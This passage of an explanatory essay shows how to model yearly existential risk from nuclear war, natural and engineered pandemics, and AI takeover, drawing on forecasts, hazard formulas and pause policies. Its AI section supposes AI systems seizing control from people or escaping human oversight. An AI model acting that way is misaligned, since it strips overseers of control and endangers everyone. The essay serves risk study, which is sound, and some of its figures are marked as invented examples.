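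The frequency and the severity distribution have to cover the same events. If the frequency comes from the expert survey, the severity distribution should include only wars that kill more than 10 million people. A frequency based on the record since 1945 requires a distribution that also includes small attacks, which might be the most common kind.

A small attack can also lead to a large war. After a deliberate detonation that wasn't a test, the median expert would quadruple their estimate of the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, and the median superforecaster would multiply theirs by 6.7. An accidental detonation wouldn't change the median forecast in either group. Roughly 15% of participants would lower their estimate after an accident, reasoning that it could frighten governments into taking more precautions.

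### The dispute about soot

In the worst scenarios, most deaths come from famine in countries that may have had no part in the war. Burning cities produce black soot. Rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere can stay there for years, blocking sunlight and damaging harvests around the world, an effect called *nuclear winter*. *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate by Xia and colleagues (2022) that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. The review also cites Reisner and colleagues, who expect the fires to produce and spread much less soot, with less severe effects.

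According to Ross, researchers largely agree that the whole world would cool substantially if a large amount of soot rose high enough. They disagree about whether it would rise that high, which depends on how much of a modern city burns, whether separate fires merge into a firestorm, how high the smoke rises and how quickly rain removes it. The National Academies committee found large uncertainties at each of these steps, and warned that past city fires may be a poor guide because building materials and fire standards have changed. The committee did no modelling of its own and excluded radioactive fallout from its study.

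Scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling, while those at American nuclear weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. Ross argues that the laboratories have an interest in their conclusion, since a first strike makes little sense if the resulting famine would also reach the attacker. That is a reason to check their assumptions carefully, but it isn't evidence of how high the smoke would rise. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

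Until the dispute is settled, a model should include both possibilities. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a study of how New Zealand could feed itself after a nuclear war, does this by including a case with no nuclear winter alongside several with different amounts of soot. The table applies the same idea to deaths. The 2 and 5 billion are rounded from Xia and colleagues, and everything else is invented:

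| Size of war | Share of nuclear wars | Deaths if little soot rises | Deaths if a lot rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single detonation | 60% | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Regional war | 30% | 50 million | 2 billion |
| Full exchange | 10% | 400 million | 5 billion |

If little soot rises, a war kills about 55 million people on average, and no war kills a tenth of humanity. If a lot of soot rises, the average is 1.1 billion, and 40% of wars kill at least a tenth of humanity. The program should draw the behaviour of soot once per run, but it can draw the season and targets separately for each war.

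### How often would a nuclear war be fatal?

*Extinction of the human species* considers a nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly. Even 5 billion deaths would leave about 3 billion survivors, and the loss would become permanent only if another disaster followed or the survivors failed to recover.

Estimates of the fatal hazard still vary widely. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 per century is about 1 in 100,000 a year. Grilo puts the yearly probability of human extinction from nuclear war at roughly 6 in a trillion, about 1.7 million times lower.

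Differing estimates of the frequency of war explain very little of that gap, since the experts' and superforecasters' medians differ only by a factor of five. If we use the experts' 0.24% a year for both, Ord's figure implies that about one nuclear catastrophe in 240 is an existential catastrophe, and Grilo's implies that about one in 400 million causes extinction. Part of this difference arises because Ord also counts collapses from which people never recover. But even if extinction made up only a tenth of Ord's figure, the two estimates would differ by a factor of 170,000.

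The main disagreement is about how bad the worst wars would be. Grilo estimates a 1 in 300,000 chance that the climatic effects of nuclear war will kill half of humanity before 2050, or about 1 in 8 million a year. The experts' median forecast in the 2022 tournament was an 8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, or 0.11% a year. Grilo's higher threshold alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 8,000 times.

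As with Grilo's estimates for collapse, a small chance that this figure is wrong adds more risk than the figure itself. Even a one in a million chance that Ord is right would add 10 in a trillion to it. Ord's figure could easily be ten or a hundred times too high, but the evidence about soot, famine and recovery is not good enough to justify near certainty that it is a million times too high.

A yearly model should therefore treat nuclear war as a mostly non-fatal catastrophe and draw the share of wars that are fatal once per run. With invented figures, that share could be zero in 90% of runs and 1 in 100 in the rest, for an average of 1 in 1,000. At the experts' frequency of nuclear war, this average gives a fatal hazard of about 1 in 400,000 a year, a quarter of Ord's.

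All other nuclear catastrophes lead to the damaged state, where the risk of nuclear war doesn't fall to zero. Countries have about 12,500 warheads between them, so even an exchange of 2,000 could leave thousands for another war.

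## Natural and engineered pandemics

Epidemics have a much longer record than nuclear war. Historians have death tolls for dozens of them, going back to the plague of Athens in 429 BC, so we can estimate the yearly hazard of a natural pandemic by counting past epidemics. There are almost no past cases of engineered pandemics to count. Williams reports that most forecasters in the 2022 tournament found no past case for most of the questions about biological weapons. The exception was attacks by states that killed at least 1,000 people, such as Japan's in China during the Second World War.

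The natural and engineered hazards also change for different reasons. The natural hazard depends on how often animal diseases jump to people, how far people travel and how good medicine is, while the engineered hazard depends on how many people are able and willing to make a dangerous pathogen. A model needs a separate hazard for each, because a single pandemic hazard would use the long record of natural epidemics to estimate a danger that barely existed for most of that period.

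A laboratory leak of an unaltered virus fits neither category neatly, since the virus is natural but people caused the outbreak. The modeller can count it in either category, but only once. If an outbreak's origin is unknown, the modeller can split it between the possible origins according to their probabilities. In the tournament, an outbreak with a 30% chance of having come from a laboratory counts as 0.3 of a leak.

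### Four centuries of epidemics

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) estimated yearly probabilities from 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and treatments ended many later epidemics early. They measured severity by *intensity*, the number of deaths per year as a share of the world's population. They used an estimate of about 32 million deaths for the Spanish flu of 1918–20, which gives an intensity of 5.7 deaths per thousand people a year.

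Marani and colleagues model severity and frequency separately. For severity, they fit a curve with a power-law tail and an exponent of about 0.71 to the intensities of the 182 epidemics with usable death tolls and durations. They assume this curve stays the same over time, but they let the number of epidemics per year vary because it changed ninefold over the period. If n epidemics happen in a year and each has a probability P of staying below some intensity, the chance that all of them do is Pⁿ. Averaging Pⁿ over the years in a 20-year window and subtracting the result from 1 gives the yearly probability of at least one epidemic above that intensity.

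On Marani and colleagues' curve, a single epidemic has about a 0.35% chance of being as intense as the Spanish flu. Around 1918, when epidemics were frequent, the yearly probability of such an event was 1.1%. At the frequency seen from 2000 to 2019, it is 0.25%, or once in 400 years. If new diseases emerged three times as often, which the researchers consider possible within decades, such an event would occur about once in 127 years.

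A study written when COVID-19 was killing about 2.5 million people a year estimates that an epidemic of that intensity will occur once in 59 years on average, a 1.7% chance each year. If COVID-19 had killed eight times as many people, as it might have without lockdowns and other measures, it would have been a once-in-209-years event. The study's summary gives a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic "similar to COVID-19" in one's lifetime, but that figure is for the 209-year event over a 100-year life. The chance of experiencing the 59-year event over the same period is 82%.

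Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023) give a newer, slightly higher estimate in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*. They put the chance of an event as deadly as COVID-19 at 2–3% a year. They simulated outbreaks because the historical record contains only a small sample of the epidemics that could happen. In the simulations, respiratory pandemics killed an average of 2.5 million people a year, and viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola killed 26,000. They call this a lower bound because they left out many kinds of pathogen. They also left out deliberate and accidental releases, so a modeller can use their figures for the natural hazard without counting engineered pandemics twice.

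A yearly average can depend heavily on one event. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* criticises another estimate, of 3.3 million deaths a year, because including the Spanish flu raises it almost tenfold. A yearly model partly avoids this problem by drawing individual epidemics, most of them small, instead of removing 2.5 million people every year. But it still needs an estimate of how often very large epidemics happen.

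### How bad can a natural pandemic get?

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years that each killed more than 1,000 people. By their middle estimates, the plague of Justinian killed 29% of humanity in the sixth century and the Black Death killed 35% in the fourteenth. The uncertainty is large, with estimates for the Black Death ranging from 75 to 200 million deaths.

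Seven of the epidemics killed more than 1% of the people alive at the time, so epidemics this deadly occurred at a rate of 0.29% a year. This is close to the 0.3% to 0.35% that the tournament's forecasters mentioned most often, although some of the seven lasted much longer than the five years their question allowed. The forecasters then adjusted their rate downwards. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, gives their median probabilities of such a natural pandemic by 2100 as 3.62% for superforecasters and 8.14% for biosecurity experts, equivalent to 0.05% and 0.11% a year.

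The forecasters' main reason for the adjustment was better medicine. One team also pointed out that many of the worst epidemics struck people with no immunity to an existing disease, as smallpox did in the Americas. In a connected world, a similar death toll would require a new human pathogen. But faster travel and older populations could make a pandemic worse. The direction of the adjustment seems right, but nobody has measured how large it should be.

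To estimate how often even larger pandemics happen, Cirillo and Taleb fitted a power law to the largest epidemics. Its exponent is about 0.6, low enough that the average death toll would be infinite without a cap. They used the 2020 world population, H = 7.7 billion, as the cap and applied it with a transformation. If L is the smallest death toll in the data, they replaced each death toll y with

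z = L − H × ln((H − y)/(H − L))

This barely changes small death tolls but stretches large ones without limit. A toll of 100 million becomes about 101 million, while 7 billion becomes about 18 billion. After fitting the curve to the stretched tolls, they converted it back so that no epidemic could kill more people than exist. The estimated average toll for epidemics with over 200,000 deaths was 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million in the record, because a short record probably misses the worst cases. The heavy tail remained when they randomly changed every death toll by up to 20%, and when they removed up to seven epidemics.

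Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, showed that a *log-normal* distribution fits the same data about as well as a power law. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, so very large events are rarer than under a power law and the average is finite. Corral generated artificial epidemics from this distribution, and they passed the tests that Cirillo and Taleb had used as evidence of a power law. A power law describes the 21 largest epidemics well, but its exponent rises as the smaller ones are removed, as we would expect if the true distribution were log-normal.

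The table compares Corral's two fitted curves, neither of which has a cap:

| Chance that an epidemic with over 1,000 deaths kills more than | Log-normal | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | 1.6% | 3.8% |
| 1 billion | 0.25% | 1.7% |
| 8 billion | 0.03% | 0.8% |

The curves differ by a factor of about two at 100 million deaths, close to the toll of the largest epidemic in the record, and by a factor of about 25 at 8 billion deaths. A modeller should therefore run the model with both curves.

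### What the record can't show about extinction

Neither curve is evidence about extinction, because both extend far beyond any past epidemic. Cirillo and Taleb describe the risk as potentially existential, but the top of their curve comes from the transformation. On their fitted curve, 31% of the pandemics that kill more than half of humanity would kill more than 99%, a figure that no past epidemic supports.

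Marani and colleagues estimate in a conference abstract that a pandemic killing most of humanity now happens at least once every 12,000 years on average. The claim doesn't appear in the main text of the published paper. Extending the paper's curve further gives a pandemic intense enough to kill everyone within a year about once every 16,000 years. At that rate, our species would have had about a 1 in 270,000 chance of surviving the past 200,000 years. Early humans probably had fewer pandemics because they lived in small, scattered groups, but a chance this low is still a good reason not to extend the curve that far.

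Our survival sets a rough limit on the share of natural pandemics that are fatal. If pandemics that kill over 1% of humanity have a yearly hazard of 0.29%, and the yearly hazard of natural extinction is below the earlier bound of 1 in 87,000, then fewer than about 1 in 250 of these pandemics cause extinction. The limit is weaker if large pandemics were much rarer for most of human history. Either way, the model should give nearly every natural pandemic a non-fatal outcome.

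### Forecasts of human-caused epidemics

Modellers have to ask people for forecasts to estimate the engineered hazard. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reported how likely 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters thought it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%.

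The participants then estimated how this chance would change if large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, had certain abilities by early 2026. For several abilities, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%. One of these abilities was matching the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

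OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025, according to a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Most participants had expected an AI system to do this only after 2030. The Institute thinks AI systems have probably met another of the conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

If we take the survey literally, the hazard for 2028 is now 1.5% instead of 0.3%, unless new safeguards lower it. But the early result may also show that the test was easier than the experts thought. Someone who expected only a much more capable system to match the virologists might now think that matching them raises the hazard by less. A modeller could allow for this by drawing a hazard between 0.3% and 1.5% for each run. Adding a separate increase for each condition that AI systems have met would be wrong, because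 the conditions overlap.

The experts also expected safeguards to work well. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI allowed half of non-experts to make a flu virus, but 0.4% if two further conditions held. Developers would have to keep the most capable models' weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) private and protect the models against attempts to bypass their restrictions. Companies that make synthetic DNA would have to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase from 0.3% to 1.25%.

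Written tests can't show whether AI would help non-experts in a laboratory. Measuring this takes a trial that gives some novices an AI system and others only ordinary resources. The only randomised trial of this kind so far, published in 2026, used AI models from mid-2025, so it can't show how much the latest models would help.

### A model of lone attackers

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk from individuals and very small groups. Its model multiplies the number of people of a given type, such as science graduates, by the share who could make a virus, the share who could carry out an attack without being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack starts an epidemic. The final input is the number of deaths in such an epidemic.

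Righetti puts the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% without further AI help. In the main AI scenario, the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus rises from 1% to 11%, and AI also helps with planning, which raises the yearly chance to about 1%. The number of people capable of an attack grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly chance grows only about sevenfold because most of the newly capable people are less likely to try. Righetti assumes that 0.3 in a million people with a doctorate in laboratory biology would try each year, compared with 0.06 in a million other science and engineering graduates.

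These estimates are very uncertain. The 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI help and 0.15% to 13% with it. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower medians of 0.1% without the help and 0.6% with it. GovAI's web summary of the report presents these medians as Righetti's own result. The report itself gives 0.15% and 1.0% and includes the inputs behind them, so those are the better figures to cite.

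Righetti's 0.15% is half the Forecasting Research Institute's 0.3%, which is plausible because the Institute's figure also covers states and larger groups. But the two estimates aren't independent, since Righetti used data from a forecasting survey that the Institute helped run.

Righetti's typical epidemic kills 2.5 million people, far fewer than 1% of humanity (about 80 million). Neither estimate gives a fatal hazard, so we need to know what share of engineered pandemics would kill everyone.

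### Splitting one rate into fatal and non-fatal parts

Clancy, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, derives such a share from the 2022 tournament. The starting point is the median probability that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years:

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Biosecurity experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |

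Clancy first adjusts for futures in which no such pandemic happens because humanity has already died out or advanced AI has transformed the world. Experts gave these futures about a 30% chance by 2100, so their 10.25% forecast rises to 14.6% in a world that still resembles ours. Superforecasters thought such futures much less likely, so their 4% rises only to 4.2%. A model that simulates AI takeover separately needs the adjusted figures. Otherwise it would remove the same pandemics twice, once in the forecast and again when an AI takeover ends the run.

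The next step is to choose a shape for the hazard. Clancy assumes a low rate until people can make much more dangerous pathogens, and a higher constant rate afterwards. The change comes in 2038 for superforecasters and 2037 for experts. The higher rates are 0.08% and 0.58% a year. (Clancy's formula gives 0.53% for the experts, but the report's tables and later calculations use 0.58%.)

Finally, Clancy takes the forecasts of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100, which after the same adjustment are 0.01% for superforecasters and 1.43% for experts. Spread over the years of higher risk, they become 0.00016% and 0.0229% a year. Dividing by the pandemic rates gives the share of pandemics that are fatal:

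| After the rise in risk | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly hazard of a pandemic that kills over 1% | 0.08% | 0.58% |
| Share that cause extinction | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| Fatal hazard | 0.00016% | 0.0229% |
| Non-fatal hazard | 0.07984% | 0.5571% |

In each simulated year, the program can draw whether a pandemic happens and, if so, whether it is fatal, meaning that it kills everyone. The experts' fatal hazard is about 140 times the superforecasters'. The experts expect pandemics about seven times as often and think each one is about twenty times as likely to be fatal, so most of the disagreement is about severity.

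The fatal share applies only to pandemics that kill over 1% of humanity. Multiplying the experts' 3.9% by the 1.5% a year for epidemics with over 100,000 deaths would wrongly give a 5.7% chance of extinction within a century, compared with 2.3% using Clancy's figures for experts.

The fatal share also depends on how the hazard is assumed to change over time. Clancy's constant rate gives the experts about a 32% chance of a pandemic by 2100, more than double the 14.6% in their adjusted forecast. This makes each pandemic look less deadly than the experts think. Dividing their forecast of extinction by their forecast of a pandemic gives a fatal share of almost 10%. The same calculation for superforecasters gives about 0.25%, close to Clancy's figure.

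Little evidence supports any of these shares. According to Williams, only seven biosecurity experts completed the final survey that asked about extinction. The shares also exclude unrecoverable collapse, so a yearly model has to include it separately among the possible outcomes of a non-fatal pandemic.

### Rising, peaking or falling

Several of the tournament's forecasters thought making a dangerous pathogen would be easier than defending against one. Righetti's inputs suggest the hazard could rise well above 1%. If everyone in the model's three groups (about 220 million people) could make a virus, roughly five people a year would try. This calculation applies guesses about intentions far outside the cases they were meant for, but it suggests that a shortage of willing attackers may not keep the hazard low.

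The tournament's forecasts suggest a peak instead. In Clancy's adjusted figures, the experts' yearly rate rises from 0.18% before 2030 to over 0.5% by the late 2030s and averages 0.13% after 2050. The superforecasters' rate rises from 0.04% to 0.08% and then falls to 0.05%. Clancy considers this weak evidence because there were only 14 experts and most of the changes are much smaller than the differences between individual forecasters.

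Risk could also peak for economic reasons. Clancy describes a model by Aschenbrenner (2020) in which growth makes the world more dangerous at first, but richer societies eventually spend much more on safety. Faster growth can then lower the total risk by shortening the dangerous period, provided people develop defences that work and pay for them in time.

In the model, DNA screening and restrictions on AI systems reduce the number of attacks, while fast vaccines, protective equipment and isolated refuges reduce deaths once an outbreak has started.

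The timing can matter as much as the strength of the defences. As an illustration, suppose the yearly hazard of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths is 1.5% until safeguards lower it to 0.4%. Both rates come from the survey's estimates for 2028, but the dates are invented:

| When safeguards take effect | Chance of at least one such epidemic in 100 years |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 33% |
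| After 10 years | 40% |
| After 30 years | 52% |
| Never | 78% |

A peak is the most reasonable central assumption, because the new abilities are arriving quickly and many of the defences are feasible but not yet in place. For each run, the program should draw a single date when defences catch up, and in some runs they should never catch up. It should also allow safeguards to fail later. For example, once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody can reliably take them back.

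## AI takeover

AI takeover has never happened, so modellers can't estimate its rate from past events, as they can at least roughly for wars and pandemics. A constant yearly rate would also fit it badly because the danger depends on what AI systems can do. The hazard is zero if no existing system is capable of taking over, whatever goals the systems have. Once one is capable, the hazard could be very high for a few months and then fall if people learn to control the system. A model therefore has to track whether such a system exists. It also needs separate hazards for people using AI to seize power and for a slow loss of human influence without any seizure.

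### What delay does to state risk and step risk

The distinction between state risk and step risk comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. With AI, state risk builds up for as long as people run a powerful system that might turn against them. Step risk comes from training a stronger system whose behaviour nobody has seen yet.

Slowing AI development prolongs exposure to state risk and does not by itself change step risk, so the case for slowing down depends on how people use the extra time. Suppose AI systems take 18 months to reach a much higher level of ability. The state risk is 1% a month, and the step risk adds 0.2 to the cumulative hazard however long the transition takes (all invented numbers). The cumulative hazard is then 0.18 + 0.2 = 0.38, which gives a 1 − e^(−0.38) = 32% chance of takeover. If the transition takes 36 months, the state risk's contribution doubles and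 the chance rises to 43%. If researchers use the extra time to halve both hazards, the chance falls to 24%.

### From one probability to a yearly schedule

Forecasters usually give a single probability of takeover for a whole period. To spread it over the years, we can split it into the chance *a* that takeover-capable AI arrives in a given year, if it hasn't arrived already, and the chance *f* that the transition fails, meaning that it ends in takeover. If *a* is constant, the chance that the transition happens and fails in year n is

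a × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹ × f

The middle factor is the chance that the AI didn't arrive in any earlier year. With invented values of 8% for *a* and 10% for *f*, the result for year 1 is 8% × 10% = 0.8%. By the start of year 10, the AI still hasn't arrived in only 47% of worlds, so the result for year 10 is about 0.38%. The yearly hazard in year 10 is slightly higher, at 0.40%, because it excludes the 5% or so of worlds that have already been lost.

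To get *f* from a forecast, we divide the forecast by the chance that the AI arrives within the period. Ord's estimate for AI is 10% over a century. If *a* is 8%, arrival within a century is practically certain, so *f* is also 10%. The table compares this schedule with a constant hazard that has the same total:

| Chance of takeover | Constant hazard | Arrival times failure |
|---|---|---|
| In year 1 | 0.11% | 0.80% |
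| In year 10 | 0.10% | 0.38% |
| In the first 20 years | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| In years 51 to 100 | 4.9% | 0.15% |
| In the whole century | 10% | 10% |

The schedule also needs a yearly hazard for worlds that come through the transition, because a system that behaves well at first could fail later. An invented hazard of 0.05% a year raises the total for the century from 10% to 13.8%. A modeller who wants to keep Ord's total has to lower *f* to about 6%.

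A short horizon can overstate the benefit of a delay. Halving *a* to 4% lowers the chance of takeover within 20 years from 8.1% to 5.6%, but lowers the chance within a century only from 10% to 9.8%. Most of the 20-year reduction is risk postponed until after the simulation ends.

An *a* of 8% gives even odds of arrival within about eight years, which is well inside the range of published forecasts for *transformative AI*, meaning AI that could do every economically valuable task better than humans. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists expected dates from 2027 to 2047. These dates are only a rough guide, because a system might be able to take over before it can do every job, or still be unable to after it can. The program should probably use a higher *f* in runs where it draws an early arrival date, since people will have had less time to prepare.

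### A month-by-month model of the transition

The failure chance *f* treats the transition as a single event. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models what happens inside it. The transition runs from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, and its monthly hazard is

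λ = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

Here *h* is the state risk of running the current system for a month, *k* is the step risk for each unit of capability gained, and *pace* is the capability gained per month. Both *h* and *k* rise as systems become more capable. *S* is the stock of *safety knowledge*, such as methods for testing AI systems and for making them pursue the intended goals. Adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to *S* halves every later hazard.

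At full speed the transition takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. That corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.386, because 1 − e^(−1.386) = 0.75. The hazard rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 a month, which would give a 70% chance of catastrophe if it lasted a month. Three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months.

In this scenario the developer normally spends 5% of its computing power on safety research, and each month of that research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan got the 8.3% figure by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Twelve months of research leave 36% of the later hazard, or 0.493. The hazard during the pause adds 0.018, giving a total of 0.511, which corresponds to a 40% risk.

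Gan then tests a policy in which the developer puts all its computing power into safety research before working on capability. Computing power quadruples every year in the model, so after a 12-month wait the developer can repeat its original capability research with an eighth of its computers instead of half. It can use the rest for more safety research or to serve customers.

| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Customer services lost over five years | Chance of catastrophe |
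|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | As assumed | None | 75% |
| 12 months of safety research, then all spare computing power to safety | 69% of the assumed level | 13% | 8% |
| The same | As assumed | 13% | 2% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% of computing power to safety | As assumed | 4.1% | 8% |

One of the two 8% results is for an expensive policy, under which customers get nothing for 30 months, and it holds even if safety research is about a third less productive than assumed. The other is for a much cheaper policy and holds only if safety research is as productive as assumed. Both require that the developer follows the plan, that the danger ends when the transition does, and that knowledge gained from early systems fully protects against later ones. The last condition matters a great deal. In another of Gan's tests, a one-year pause at the start cuts the risk by 60 percentage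 points if early knowledge keeps its value, but by 44 points if half of it becomes useless during the transition. If safety research achieves nothing, one proposed limit on capability research raises the risk by 5.4 points, because it only adds state risk.

The main inputs are assumptions, not measurements. The 75%, the 40% and the 18 months come from *How to pace the US frontier*, in which the AI Futures Project, a group that models the speed of AI progress, proposes ways to regulate AI companies. The group says it is highly uncertain and gives the numbers "for the sake of example". Gan added the assumption that a 12-month pause would achieve the 40%.

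The results change roughly in proportion to the starting risk. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), finds that moving computing power from customers to safety research early in the transition cuts the risk from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is 25%. In both cases the policy removes about half of the cumulative hazard. Gan's model is therefore better evidence about how much a policy would reduce the risk than about how large the risk is.

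The AI Futures Project also suggests capping each company's existential risk at, for example, 1% a month. For one company, 18 months at that cap give a 1 − 0.99¹⁸ = 16.5% chance of catastrophe. With three companies at the cap, the chance is 42%, close to the group's own figure of 40%. The group calls the threshold enormously high and contrasts it with American aviation rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

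Yearly steps are too coarse to capture a hazard that grows 250-fold in 18 months. A modeller can switch to monthly steps when the transition begins, or keep the transition as one event and use a model like Gan's to choose *f*. In Gan's scenario, *f* would be between 2% and 75%, depending on the policy and how well safety research works.

### Is it safer to go faster?

If existing technologies, such as nuclear weapons, already endanger the world, halting technological growth is risky too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may be high. Growth can bring protective technologies sooner and, as in Aschenbrenner's earlier model, raise spending on safety.

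In an earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) start with a hazard that depends only on the level of technology. The cumulative hazard is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all levels. Passing through a dangerous level twice as fast halves the cumulative hazard from it, while staying forever at any level with a positive hazard makes catastrophe certain. This argument concerns state risk. If each new technology is instead an experiment with its own chance of disaster, going faster only makes the experiments happen sooner, and the total risk stays the same.

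The argument also depends on protective technologies speeding up along with dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², where t is time and the divisor represents protections that improve over time regardless of the level of technology. If technology grows like (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2 and civilisation has a 13.5% chance of surviving forever. If it grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain. AI development resembles this counterexample if safety research takes years of human work that better AI can't shorten, and the main model if AI systems can do much of that research.

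In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) also argues against long delays, but bases his argument on the interests of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Building it immediately would then raise life expectancy if the chance *x* that it kills everyone were below 97%, because (1 − *x*) × 1,400 would be greater than 40.

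Bostrom finds that if waiting makes the system safer, the best delay is usually no more than a few years. The best delay is longest when safety progress is moderate, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and achieves little if it is very slow. He expects safety progress to be fastest just after the first capable system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

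These thresholds don't apply to a model of civilisation's survival, because most of the harm from waiting in Bostrom's calculation is that individuals die of ordinary causes. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work. Suppose each year of waiting cuts the chance of failure by a tenth. If the yearly hazard of waiting is *h*, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the chance of failure is above h/(0.1 + 0.9h). Someone with 40 years left faces an *h* of about 2.5% a year and should stop waiting once the chance of failure falls to about 20%. A civilisation with an invented background hazard of 0.1% a year should wait until it falls to about 1%.

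Gan and Bostrom also differ on when to pause. Under Gan's main assumptions, an immediate one-year pause is best and cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. Pausing halfway through the transition is better only if stronger systems make safety research more productive and early knowledge loses value. If productivity triples over the transition and half the knowledge loses its value, the best pause starts in month 9 and leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. This advantage is small, and a late pause depends on people recognising the right moment and being able to stop.

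### What forecasters expect

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about catastrophes directly caused by AI. As in the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe had to kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios, with the implied yearly hazard since the previous date in brackets:

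| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% (0.02%) | 1% (0.05%) | 2% (0.02%) |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work | 1% (0.22%) | 5% (0.21%) | 10% (0.11%) |

The fivefold difference by 2100 supports making the hazard depend on capability. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario, compared with roughly 30% in the slow one. The hazard falls after 2050 in both scenarios, but this may only reflect uncertainty about how high the hazard is, as with any falling forecast.

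These figures include AI-caused disasters that leave humans in charge and exclude takeovers that kill few people, so they are not forecasts of takeover. For takeover itself, Gan cites a 2022 estimate of 25% by 2100 from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5% to 10%. The AI Futures Project's 75% estimate applies only to a transition at full speed, so it isn't comparable with forecasts that include slower transitions or none.

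Some people put the risk close to zero. Others, many of them economists according to Growiec and Prettner, think both the fear of extinction and the hope of explosive growth are hugely exaggerated. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were close to this view, with a median probability of 1% for extinction from all causes by 2100.

A low estimate of takeover risk can come from doubting that takeover-capable AI will arrive or from doubting that it would take over if it did. Suppose one sceptic thinks such a system has a 0.1% chance of arriving each year and a 10% chance of taking over if it arrives, while another puts these chances at 8% and 1%. Both estimate the risk over a century at about 1%. If the system arrived tomorrow, the first sceptic's estimate would rise to 10% and the second's would stay at 1%. A modeller should therefore ask for the two probabilities separately, and should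 include runs in which *f* is practically zero.

Rapid progress in AI since 2022 has weakened the case for expecting advanced AI to arrive very late. It provides much less evidence about whether people could control such a system, and none of these forecasts has a record of success on that question. A modeller has little basis for choosing between an *f* of 1% and one of 25%, and this choice affects the result more than any plausible change in the arrival date.

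### Failed attempts

Many models treat takeover as all or nothing. Growiec and Prettner expect a successful takeover to be irreversible, because AI systems would improve much faster than the people trying to regain control. They also argue that people must get such a system's goals right on the first critical try. Extinction could follow at once, or later if the system gained a new ability or learned something that changed its plans. This difference in timing matters only if the modeller reports takeover and extinction separately.

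A takeover attempt might fail because the system can do great damage but can't win, or because people shut it down in time. The outcome is then a non-fatal catastrophe, or just a warning. Forecasters expect smaller AI disasters to be far more common than catastrophic ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050. Most such events wouldn't be takeover attempts. The causes forecasters named most often were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure.

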